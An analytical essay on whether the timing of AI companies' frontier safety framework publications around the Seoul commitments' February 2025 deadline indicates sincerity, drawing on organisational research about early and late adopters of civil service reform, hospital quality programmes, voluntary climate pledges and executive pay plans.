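# Early and late adopters of frontier AI safety frameworks: does timing show sincerity?

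## Safety frameworks and the February 2025 deadline

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will test them for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one before the next summit, due in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined them later. Twelve of the twenty kept the promise to publish: three had done so before the Seoul summit, two did so in the summer after it, and seven around the deadline.

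Research on how policies spread among organisations suggests that early adopters want a policy's practical effects, while late adopters want to look legitimate. If this were also true of AI developers, these dates would help a regulator or customer judge how far to rely on each framework. Whether it is true depends partly on three easily confused questions: what a framework commits a company to, what the companies promised in Seoul, and what it would mean for a company to be sincere.

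### What a safety framework contains

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, define these policies as a developer's advance commitments to take safety measures if a model crosses a specific threshold of dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve published frameworks, uses a looser definition that includes any policy on how a company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The looser definition suits a study of sincerity better because some of the twelve frameworks have no capability thresholds, and excluding them would remove some of the cases in which a reader might most reasonably doubt the company's intentions.

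Most frameworks have capability thresholds, which work in roughly the same way. The developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model's abilities to large-scale harm, and asks what the AI model would have to be able to do to make that harm possible. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold. The developer then runs evaluations, which are tests of the relevant abilities, usually before release and often during training. It has to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test can miss abilities and make the model look safer than it is.

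A model that reaches the threshold requires stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model, and others limit what users can get the released model to do. Under many frameworks, the company will hold back the release or stop development if the safeguards are not ready. METR, the non-profit research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The survey lists nine recurring elements in all, including arrangements for oversight and rules for updating the document, though not every framework has all nine.

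For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. Once a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also have appropriate security controls in place while it is still developing the model. The rule has a clear trigger and consequence, but it lets OpenAI decide what counts as meaningful help, sufficient safeguards and appropriate security, so a reader would have to settle what those terms require before judging whether the company had broken the rule.

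### What the companies promised in Seoul

The promise appears in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), or the Seoul commitments. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. It also undertook to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations that would cross them. Thresholds could be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

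Companies agreed to keep developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve that, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

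The text leaves the companies considerable discretion. It describes the commitments as voluntary, sets no penalty for publishing a framework late or not at all, and appoints nobody to judge whether a framework is good enough. Companies assess the remaining risk themselves. They may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly, and they may withhold details whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A signatory whose models had fallen behind might argue that it had nothing to put in a framework, although the text doesn't explicitly exempt it from publishing. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North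 America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

The publication dates are more informative because the governments set no formal penalty for missing the deadline. If there had been a fine, publishing on time would have shown little except a wish to avoid it. Several companies missed the deadline, so even one that published in the final week did something that some of its peers did not.

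### Who published, and when

The dates of the earliest frameworks come from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2023) announced its policy almost seventeen months before the Paris deadline, and OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its own three months after Anthropic. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. The South Korean internet company NAVER (2024) published its framework within a month of signing and posted an English text in August. Magic, a Californian start-up that builds coding models, had published its policy by early July, when *Import AI 378* (Clark, 2024) described it as close in spirit to those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

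Meta (2025) and then G42 (2025), an AI company from Abu Dhabi, published their frameworks in the week before the Paris summit. The dates of the remaining five are less exact, but the March 2025 edition of METR's survey already covers all of them and links to a Cohere document marked February 2025 and an xAI draft from the same month.

| Group | Signatory | Joined | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
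| Early | Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 |
| Early | OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 |
| Early | Google DeepMind (signed as Google) | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 |
| Interim | Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 |
| Interim | Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | By 6 July 2024 |
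| Deadline | Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
| Deadline | G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 |
| Deadline | Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Deadline | xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft |
| Deadline | Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 |
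| Deadline | Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| Deadline | NVIDIA | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |
| Non-publisher | IBM | May 2024 | Only a summary of existing AI governance | None by December 2025 |
| Non-publisher | Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | Only a framework for on-device AI | None by December 2025 |
| Non-publisher | Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | None by December 2025 |
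| Non-publisher | Mistral AI | May 2024 | None | None by December 2025 |
| Non-publisher | Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | None by December 2025 |
| Non-publisher | Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None | None by December 2025 |
| Non-publisher | MiniMax | February 2025 | None | None by December 2025 |
| Non-publisher | 01.AI | February 2025 | None | None by December 2025 |

The dates are for the first version of each framework. Companies have since revised their frameworks, some many times. METR, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy.

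IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. Both published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, and in March 2025 METR called these similar to the twelve frameworks. But METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, does not list either company as a publisher. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document is about AI that runs on devices such as phones. Excluding them seems right, since signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks", but it is a judgement about content. Counting every document that a signatory offered would give fourteen publishers.

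The four later signatories make the timing even harder to interpret. According to MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, the British government added NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Magic had published its policy some seven months before it was added, so the Seoul deadline cannot have bound it at the time. NVIDIA published within weeks of joining, while Meta, which had signed in May 2024, took more than eight months. The two companies are grouped together because they published around the same date, but NVIDIA would be one of the quickest and Meta one of the slowest if the time were counted from when each signed. Google DeepMind counts as early by four days, which is less time than it takes to write a framework of that kind.

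Such details matter because there are only three early publishers and seven deadline publishers. If six of the ten companies shared some good practice that had nothing to do with timing, there would still be a one in six chance that all three early publishers were among them. Even the cleanest split, with the practice in all three early companies and none of the other seven, would occur by chance once in 120 times. A clear contrast between the groups can therefore be suggestive, but reclassifying one company may be enough to undo it.

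The twelve companies that published frameworks also did not necessarily do everything they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline and found that most had not met every component of the commitment. Its examples were Mistral AI, which had published no framework, and Meta and xAI, which had each published one.

### What "sincere" can mean

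A company adopts a framework sincerely if it means the document to guide its decisions, even when following it would be expensive. Adoption is symbolic if the company adopts a policy for appearances, with little intention of letting it change its decisions. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does.

Symbolic adoption and decoupling often occur together, but symbolic adoption concerns a company's intentions, while decoupling concerns its conduct. A company can adopt a framework sincerely and still fall short of it, because its evaluation team is understaffed or because a rival's release has cut testing time from months to days. A company might also publish a framework for show, then hire staff to maintain it who take the work seriously and start to delay releases. Outside pressure can have the same effect, such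 as a law that obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California's law has done this since January 2026.

Asking whether a company was sincere means asking at least why it published its framework, whether it meant to comply, and whether it did. The answer to one question does not settle the others. Some reasons for publishing are technical and concern what the policy does inside the company, such as giving engineers a settled procedure for testing a new model. Others concern legitimacy, the acceptance of the company by governments, customers and peers as an organisation that behaves properly. A company that publishes purely for legitimacy may fully intend to comply, since it would lose that acceptance if it publicly breached its policy. A company with good technical reasons may value the testing procedure but have no intention of halting a model that its competitors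 are about to match.

Motive, intention and conduct also require different evidence. Outsiders can look up when a company published its framework, but they can seldom learn why except through the company's own statements, which it has an interest in shaping. An intention to comply shows mainly when complying would hurt the company, and a framework may go years without such a test. Conduct should be the easiest of the three to check, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

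Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and Meta published its own in the week before the Paris summit. Can an outsider reliably infer from these dates why each company published, whether it meant to keep to its framework, or whether it has done so? The dates bear most directly on why the companies published. Drawing conclusions about their intentions or conduct requires further assumptions about how companies behave.

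## The studies that linked timing to motive

The belief that early and late adopters have different motives comes mainly from two American studies. One followed city governments as they changed how they hired staff, and the other compared hospitals that had adopted a popular management programme. Both teams inferred motives from who adopted and when, and the hospital team also looked at exactly what each hospital adopted.

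These studies share the conclusion that adoption has two stages, with practical benefits attracting early adopters and legitimacy attracting late ones. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010), in *Made to Fit*, treat this as the weaker of two arguments about legitimacy. In the stronger one, the practice never works well, and even the first adopters take it up because it suits prevailing values or outsiders expect it. If the stronger argument held for safety frameworks, an early publication date would not be evidence that a company had technical reasons for adopting one.

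### Civil service reform in US cities

In the late nineteenth century, most American cities had a patronage system, in which elected politicians gave municipal jobs to their supporters and could dismiss anyone who had backed the other side. Civil service reform introduced hiring on merit, often through competitive exams, and barred politicians from firing staff for political reasons. Hardly any cities had adopted it at first, but by the 1930s it was very common. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) studied its spread between 1880 and 1935 in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*.

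Some states required their cities to adopt the reform, and others let cities decide. The study included 74 cities from three states that required it and 93 chosen at random from the rest of the country, according to AcaWiki's online summary of the article, *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*. Anzia and Trounstine (2024), in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, identify the three states as New York, which passed its law in 1883; Massachusetts, which passed its law in 1884; and Ohio, which covered police and fire departments in 1902 and extended the rule in 1908.

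Where the state required the reform, it spread quickly and directly from the state to each city. Adoption dates in New York and Ohio therefore mostly reflect when the legislature acted, and they don't show whether a city adopted early because it badly needed better administration or late because it cared about appearances. The argument about motive depends on the other 93 cities, where the reform spread gradually and each government could decide for itself.

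For those cities, Tolbert and Zucker began with characteristics that should have made the reform more useful, such as a large population or many immigrants. A large and growing city had more services to run, and patronage was a poor way to staff them. If cities adopted the reform to solve these problems, the cities with the most severe problems should have adopted it first. They did in the early years, when a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, but in the later years the same characteristics no longer predicted adoption.

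Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities' reasons for adopting civil service reform changed over time. The early cities wanted to solve problems that the reform was meant to address. By the time the later ones acted, civil service had become the accepted way to run a city, so a government might adopt it whether or not it had those problems.

The first half of this inference is fairly strong, although it depends on which characteristics count as signs of need. Accounts of the study differ on illiteracy. According to AcaWiki, Tolbert and Zucker expected illiterate residents to increase a city's need for reform, and found this feature among the first adopters. Anzia and Trounstine instead say the study found that early adopters had smaller shares of illiterate residents and of manufacturing workers, which suggests a larger middle class. If they are right, high literacy may indicate that voters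 wanted reform more than that the administration was in trouble. Literacy would still be a local characteristic that predicted adoption, but it would not clearly be a sign of need.

The second half is weaker because it infers a motive from the absence of a correlation. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) repeat the sociologist Richard Scott's criticism that most evidence of this type is indirect. It supports the claim that technical and economic factors stopped driving adoption better than the claim that a wish for legitimacy took over. A researcher could show from newspapers or professional journals that civil service had become respectable by 1930 and still not know whether a particular city council adopted it to gain respectability.

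The correlation could have faded in at least three other ways. The most obvious is that later adopters had practical or political reasons that the study did not measure. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, examined 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that political arrangements, such as the length of officials' terms and whether a city elected its council at large, helped to determine when and where reform happened. Anzia and Trounstine collected data on more than 1,000 municipal governments and found that cities whose firefighters had organised early were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the first decades of the twentieth century. Firefighters stood to gain secure jobs from civil service and campaigned for it. In Salem, Oregon, they dropped leaflets over the whole city in 1932 in support of a civil service ordinance. In a study without data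 on firefighters, a city that gave in to such a campaign would appear to have had no local reason to adopt.

The second possible explanation is statistical. If large cities adopt first, the remaining cities are mostly smaller and closer in size, so size can't predict much about which of them adopt, even if it still matters as much to the decision.

Tolbert and Zucker later supplied the third explanation themselves, in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations* (1994). They argue that decision-makers watch what happens to organisations that have already adopted a policy. The more adopters there are, the more likely an observer is to conclude that the policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the less the observer relies on their own assessment. A city that adopted civil service in 1925 because dozens of others had tried it successfully would have had a technical reason, but its population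 and demographics might not have predicted the decision.

Ansari and colleagues suggest one way to tell learning from conformity. When a practice spreads because organisations draw conclusions from one another's choices, adoption can reverse suddenly as new information arrives, whereas a practice that has become a social norm tends to last. Anzia and Trounstine note that cities rarely dropped civil service once they had it. That fits the norm explanation, but it also fits a reform that worked, or one whose beneficiaries were by then well placed to defend it.

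### Quality management in US hospitals

Total quality management (TQM) is a programme of continuous improvement in which an organisation tries to reduce errors and raise the quality of its work. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, used surveys and archival records to study its adoption in more than 2,700 US hospitals. They examined both when each hospital adopted TQM and what it adopted, which the city study had largely left aside. Policies with the same name can differ a good deal. Many early civil service systems, for example, covered only certain departments, most often police and fire.

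TQM suited this question because it is a collection of practices, and a hospital could adopt some without the others. The researchers measured conformity by how closely a hospital's practices matched the pattern other adopters had introduced, and they counted departures from that pattern as tailoring. As a hypothetical example, if most hospitals combined staff training with patient surveys and regular reviews of errors, a hospital that did all three would count as conforming. One that skipped the surveys and concentrated on delays in its operating theatres would count as tailoring.

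This measures how much a hospital differed from other hospitals, and treating that difference as deliberate tailoring requires an assumption. A hospital that introduced half the programme and then lost interest might also look unusual. A hospital with ordinary problems might choose the standard package after careful thought.

The study mainly found that early adopters tailored their programmes and later ones took the standard form. The researchers had also predicted that conformity would be associated with greater legitimacy and lower efficiency, and AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Customization or conformity?*, reports strong support for their overall theory. The study measured legitimacy using a national accreditation organisation's ratings, which was an improvement on the city study, where legitimacy was used to explain whatever the cities' characteristics could not.

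Many of the hospitals belonged to alliances or to larger hospital systems. The researchers expected that having many partners that had also adopted TQM would make early adopters conform less and late adopters conform more. The findings were consistent with this. One plausible explanation is that early partners traded practical advice about adapting the programme, while later ones passed on an expectation of what a proper programme looked like.

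Westphal and colleagues concluded that early adopters customised TQM to improve efficiency, and that later adopters gained legitimacy from the standard form. The legitimacy finding is evidence of motive only if late adopters adopted TQM in order to gain legitimacy. A hospital that copied the standard programme in the hope of treating patients better might have earned the same rating. The efficiency result makes it less likely that late adopters copied the standard form because experience had shown it to be the best, since conformity should then have gone with higher efficiency. But they may simply have been wrong about what would work. Researchers who later reanalysed the hospital data questioned whether the two motives divide so neatly between early and late adopters.

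Hospitals also had less freedom than the 93 cities. Staw and Epstein note that a hospital must meet accreditation standards or face severe sanctions, so it has little choice about following accepted practice. A hospital that adopted the standard form late may have been trying to protect its accreditation rather than to win admiration. Its position was in some ways closer to that of a city in New York or Ohio.

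Staw and Epstein studied whether a broader group of companies benefited from fashionable management techniques. Companies associated with popular techniques such as TQM did not perform better economically, but outsiders admired them more and considered them more innovative and better managed, and their chief executives earned more. A company can evidently improve its reputation through a practice that does little for its results, even without oversight from an accreditation body. However, Staw and Epstein did not separate early adopters from late ones, so their findings support the idea that companies had a motive for symbolic adoption but do not show which companies acted on it.

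### What the model predicts for AI developers

If the two-stage model applies to safety frameworks, a company's characteristics should predict early publication but not publication around the deadline. Late frameworks should also be thinner or more standard than early ones, and late publishers should do less of what their frameworks require. The studies support these predictions to very different degrees.

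These studies also apply best where organisations are free to choose. In 1994, Tolbert and Zucker recommended testing such theories where no powerful body is trying to compel adoption, by law or by withholding resources, or else comparing free adoption directly with required adoption. The Seoul commitments fall between free and required adoption, because they were voluntary but the governments that had asked for them could also regulate the companies or buy from them. The early publishers had made no such promise, so the early and late groups differ in the pressure they faced as well as in their timing. Laws that now require some developers to publish create a case more like that of the 74 cities.

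#### Characteristics should predict early publication only

The first prediction comes directly from the city study. For AI developers, the equivalent of a large, badly run city might be a company whose models were approaching dangerous capabilities, or one that already employed many people to study severe risks. Either would have had more use for a settled procedure in 2023 than a company whose models were well behind.

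Anyone testing this theory on AI companies has to choose which characteristics to compare before looking at the dates, because any three early publishers will have something in common and the theory is loose enough to fit most of it. For example, large cities adopted civil service reform early, but Tolbert and Zucker cite research on American radio broadcasting in which smaller, less competitive firms were often the first to try an innovation whose advantages were unclear. A finding that larger AI companies published first could therefore be taken as support for the theory, and so could a finding that smaller ones did.

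The other half of the prediction is even harder to test, because it requires a correlation to be absent. At the start of 2025, fifteen of the twenty eventual signatories had no framework. Seven of them published around the deadline and eight did not. Suppose that eight of the fifteen had some characteristic, and that five of those eight published, compared with two of the seven without it. Companies with the characteristic would have published at more than twice the rate of the others, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in five. A real influence could easily go unnoticed among fifteen companies, so the disappearance of a correlation would mean very little, whereas among 93 cities it was at least worth explaining.

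#### Late frameworks should be thinner or more standard

The hospital study supports only the second half of this. Its late adopters took the normal form of TQM, which was not necessarily a smaller programme. Ansari and colleagues give the general reason, which is that organisations have more room to adapt a practice while it is new, before growing pressure to conform reduces the variation. In their 1994 paper, Tolbert and Zucker likewise expected versions of a practice to become more alike as people developed clearer theories of its purpose.

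The expectation that late frameworks will be thin comes from the idea of symbolic adoption. A company that wants a document mainly for show has little reason to spend months on it or to accept commitments that could delay a product. But a thin framework can also be unusual, for example if it leaves out capability thresholds when most others have them. The hospital measure would count such a framework as tailored, and so as a sign of technical reasons for adoption rather than symbolic ones. Length and completeness therefore need to be compared separately from similarity.

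Similarity is also hard to interpret, because the first frameworks became models for the rest. If a company writing in January 2025 borrowed heavily from Anthropic's policy, a simple comparison of all twelve frameworks would make Anthropic look like a conformist too. Comparing each framework only with those already public when it appeared would be fairer. Even then, the companies that published for the deadline were working from a list of contents they had agreed to in Seoul, which would make their frameworks more alike whatever their reasons for publishing. The early publishers had no such list.

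#### Late publishers should follow through less

Neither study establishes this prediction. The city study looked at the formal adoption of civil service rules, which politicians could still find ways around. The hospital study came closer because it looked at the practices hospitals used, but it found that late adopters conformed more closely to the standard programme, not that they had adopted TQM in name only.

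The prediction comes instead from an older argument about decoupling. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, and that these structures may have little connection with daily work. Tolbert and Zucker were sceptical of how far others had taken this, and wrote in 1994 that research had not shown whether organisations regularly decouple structure from practice. They also questioned why a structure would continue to impress anybody if everyone knows it changes nothing.

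That puzzle suggests a narrower prediction. A company that wants legitimacy has more reason to keep promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing an evaluation report with each major model, than those they can't, such as testing a model thoroughly during training or giving the safety team a real say over a release. The gap between early and late publishers should therefore be widest on the promises that are hardest to check, and late publishers' good conduct in public would be only weak evidence against the two-stage model.

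A fair comparison would also need to cover the same length of time for every company, because the early publishers have had months longer to break their commitments.

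## What later research says about late adopters

Later researchers asked hospital executives why they had adopted a policy, which neither Tolbert and Zucker nor Westphal and colleagues had done. Others checked what organisations did with a policy after adopting it. Late adopters seem to implement policies less fully, but the evidence that they care more about legitimacy than early adopters do is much weaker.

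### Hospital executives' own reasons

Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, returned to TQM in American hospitals. They used a survey sent to 5,492 hospitals, of which 3,303 (60%) replied. Of these, 2,230 had adopted TQM, and their chief executives rated possible reasons for the decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

Kennedy and Fiss sorted the reasons by whether they were economic or social, and by whether they concerned achieving a gain or avoiding a loss. The table gives a made-up example of each combination.

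| | Achieving a gain | Avoiding a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Lowering the cost of treatment | Not losing patients to hospitals that already have TQM |
| Social | Becoming known as a leading hospital | Not looking backward when other hospitals have TQM |

Kennedy and Fiss found that early adopters tended to want both economic and social gains, while late adopters tended to want to avoid both economic and social losses. This contradicts the two-stage model, which predicts that early adopters would mostly give economic reasons and late adopters would mostly give social ones. Kennedy and Fiss concluded that both motives are present throughout, but that executives come to see a new practice less as an opportunity and more as a threat.

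This makes sense if the value of a practice depends on how many others have it. When few hospitals have TQM, a hospital can distinguish itself by adopting it, and nobody will criticise one that doesn't. Once most have it, adopting it attracts little notice, but a hospital without it may have to explain itself to its board or to the companies that pay for its patients' care. Legitimacy can therefore matter to both early and late adopters, though only the late adopters are worried about losing it.

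Hospitals whose executives wanted gains from TQM also tended to implement it more extensively than those whose executives wanted to avoid losses. A plausible explanation is that a hospital can lower its costs or become known for excellent care only if the programme works, whereas a hospital that merely wants to avoid standing out may only need to say that it has a programme.

If so, wanting legitimacy is a poor warning sign on its own, because a hospital that wants others to admire its care has a strong reason to implement TQM properly.

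An obvious weakness of the survey is that executives may not remember or admit why they adopted TQM. They gave their reasons afterwards, so executives whose programmes had gone well might have recalled being ambitious, and those whose programmes had stalled might have recalled being pushed. That could create a link between motives and implementation even if there was none at the time. Embarrassment about caring for appearances is less of a problem, because it would lower the ratings of social reasons but would not explain why early and late adopters differed unless one group was more embarrassed.

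### Late adopters can benefit too

The organisational theorist Lex Donaldson made a simpler objection to the two-stage model. He argued that if a reform works, it also benefits those who adopt it late. Hiring on merit could have given a city more competent staff whether the city introduced it in 1885 or 1925.

Donaldson's objection implies that lateness is evidence against technical reasons for adopting a policy only if the policy had stopped being useful, or had never been useful to organisations like the late adopters. It does not establish that late adopters had such reasons. A researcher would need to know what they gained, which the study of cities did not measure. Even a finding that they gained less would not settle their motives. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) cites research by Naveh, Marcus and Moon in which the first companies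 to adopt ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management, performed better than later adopters. The later companies might still have expected the standard to help them.

Some researchers have looked for the broader pattern, in which practical needs give way to social pressure, and have not found it. Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the Limits of the New Institutionalism*, followed 631 private US liberal arts colleges. These colleges had strong traditions against vocational teaching, yet many introduced professional and vocational courses. Students' changing preferences and local economic conditions were good predictors of which colleges did so. The colleges became less alike over time, and they generally did not copy the most prestigious among them. Those that added the courses did no worse in enrolment or survival, and often did better.

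The colleges differ from a late adopter copying a respectable policy, because they were moving away from what their profession respected. But they do show that practical needs can continue to drive decisions in a field with strong social expectations, so it can be wrong to assume that those expectations have taken over.

*Institutional Change in Large Law Firms* (Sherer and Lee, 2002) found that practical motives and legitimacy motives were hard to separate even among the first firms to change. Large American law firms had traditionally promoted their junior lawyers to partner or made them leave. When good lawyers became scarce, some firms created other career tracks. The shortage gave firms a practical reason to experiment, but prestigious firms were better placed to go first because their reputations protected them from criticism. Legitimacy therefore mattered early on, because firms that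 already had it could risk some of it.

### A voluntary climate programme for electric utilities

The Seoul commitments are more like a voluntary environmental pledge than a hospital programme. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied such a pledge, the Climate Challenge programme, which the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran from 1995 to 2000. Each company that joined set its own target for reducing, avoiding, or capturing and storing greenhouse gases, and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but could not penalise a company for missing its target, and companies could leave at any time. The industry hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary, and the department acknowledged that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for it.

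Delmas and Montes-Sancho had data on 132 large utilities. After more than a year of negotiating the rules, 62 joined early, at a March 1995 ceremony that Vice President Al Gore attended. Another 21 joined between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 did not join.

The researchers first estimated how a utility's circumstances affected its chances of joining early, joining late or staying out. They then used these estimates to compare utilities' carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000. The first step was meant to separate the effect of joining from the circumstances that made a utility likely to join.

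#### Only the early joiners had lower emissions

Early joiners emitted an estimated 0.486 tons less per megawatt-hour than utilities that stayed out, a statistically significant difference. Late joiners emitted an estimated 0.194 tons more, but that difference was not significant. The estimate for late joiners is imprecise because there were only 21 of them, but even the favourable end of its 95% confidence interval is a reduction only half as large as the early joiners'. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from the utilities that stayed out.

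The direction of the early joiners' result is more believable than its size, because Delmas and Montes-Sancho give two incompatible figures for the size. They describe it as a relative decrease of 14.1%, but in their worked example a utility's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a decrease of about 70%.

It is also unclear how much of the difference arose during the programme. The model compares utilities' emission rates from 1996 onwards without adjusting for their rates before they joined. It does adjust for spending on pollution controls and the share of electricity from fossil fuels, but some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start in other ways. And a company that met its target by planting trees would have kept its promise without lowering its power stations' emission rate.

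These problems matter more for judging the programme than for working out what an early date indicates. If utilities that were already cleaner tended to join early, joining early would still indicate a cleaner utility, even if the programme changed nothing.

Other evidence suggests that the programme's disappointing overall result was not unusual. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite an earlier evaluation of the programme's first years, covering 50 utilities, that also found no significant difference between participants and others. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested agreements in which participants could pledge an emissions target, which the group approved by majority vote. In some versions, participants paid a penalty for missing the target. The agreements did not reduce emissions. The experiment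 did not compare early and late joiners, so it is evidence about how far to trust voluntary pledges in general, not about whether their timing is informative.

#### The early joiners were under more pressure

The early joiners of the climate programme were under more pressure than the late ones. In the two-stage model, by contrast, early adopters are relatively free of outside pressure, so their decisions are supposed to reveal a practical need.

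One measure of pressure was how often a state's members of Congress voted for environmental causes, scored from 0 to 100. A utility in a state that scored 20 points higher had about 1.5 times the odds of joining early rather than late. Belonging to the main trade association roughly doubled those odds, and being among the four largest sellers of electricity in a state more than tripled them. Early joiners also spent more on dealing with their regulators. None of these characteristics significantly distinguished late joiners from utilities that never joined.

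These estimates come from 638 yearly records of only 132 companies, so they are less certain than estimates from 638 independent records would be. Two other measures of pressure made no significant difference: the share of state employees who worked on the environment, and local membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The pressure seems to have come more from legislators, regulators and other companies in the industry than from the public.

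Delmas and Montes-Sancho also argue, independently of their data, that a utility that only wanted to run more efficiently could have made the same improvements without joining a public programme. Joining at any date therefore suggests some interest in how outsiders see the company. The same is true of publishing a safety framework, since a company can test its models and set internal limits without telling anyone.

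Greater pressure on early joiners is consistent with their lower emissions, because pressure can make a company do more as well as make it pretend to. Early joiners were large, well connected and closely watched, so regulators and campaigners were more likely to notice if they did nothing. They had also invested more in pollution controls, and the government had suggested that reductions recorded under the programme might count towards future legal requirements.

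Late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined, so they had more left to do. They may also have thought their own efforts would hardly matter, since the Department of Energy announced in October 1996 that participants had promised cuts equal to 45% of what the United States had pledged internationally. Staying out had also become embarrassing. A non-profit group had put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A company in that position had a reason to sign but little reason to act afterwards, which is close to what Kennedy and Fiss found among hospitals that wanted to avoid losses.

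#### Comparing the utilities with the Seoul signatories

Delmas and Montes-Sancho measured when a company joined the programme, not when it acted on its promise. By that measure, the early joiners of the Seoul commitments are the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024, and the late joiners are the four added in February 2025. The early joiners therefore include Meta, Microsoft and most of the other companies that published frameworks around the deadline in early 2025, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published earlier.

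Ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework, compared with two of the four late ones, one of which already had its framework when it joined. With so few late joiners, we can infer almost nothing about whether they took the promise less seriously. The evidence from the utilities supports the general point that companies that join a voluntary scheme after its launch may do less. It gives weaker support for any particular ranking of the companies that published frameworks.

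### Pay plans that companies adopted and did not use

The utilities' emissions are an indirect measure of whether they took the programme seriously, because many other things affect them. Executive pay is a more direct test. In the 1980s, shareholders complained that chief executives were serving their own interests, and many large American companies responded with long-term incentive plans. Under such a plan, a chief executive receives shares or cash only if the company meets performance targets over several years. But a company can announce a plan, make no awards under it and continue to pay its chief executive as before.

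*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that many made little or no use of the plans they had adopted. Early adopters were more likely to use them to tie the chief executive's interests to those of shareholders. The researchers suggested that later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy by appearing to control their executives.

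Among the later studies, this study matches the two-stage model most closely, and it includes evidence of what the companies did, which the studies of cities and hospitals lacked. The legitimacy explanation is still an inference. A plan that pays nothing is good evidence that the company did not mean it to change the chief executive's pay, but the company might have been trying to placate a particular group of investors, or the chief executive might have defeated a board that sincerely wanted the change.

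Westphal and Zajac's other results suggest that the last possibility was common. Companies that had powerful chief executives or had performed poorly were especially likely to leave their plans unused. Two companies that adopted plans in the same year might therefore have behaved very differently, depending on who controlled the board.

#### Investors rewarded unused plans

In a follow-up study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) examined 408 companies and found 197 adoptions between 1985 and 1991. In 102 of these (52%), the company made no awards under the plan. The researchers checked whether the awards had come later, and found that every company that used its plan had announced its first awards when it adopted the plan.

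Over the two days around the announcement, share prices rose an average of 2.13% more than expected at companies that did not use their plans and 1.85% more at companies that did. The gains lasted more than a year. They were larger when the company explained the plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders, whether or not it went on to use the plan.

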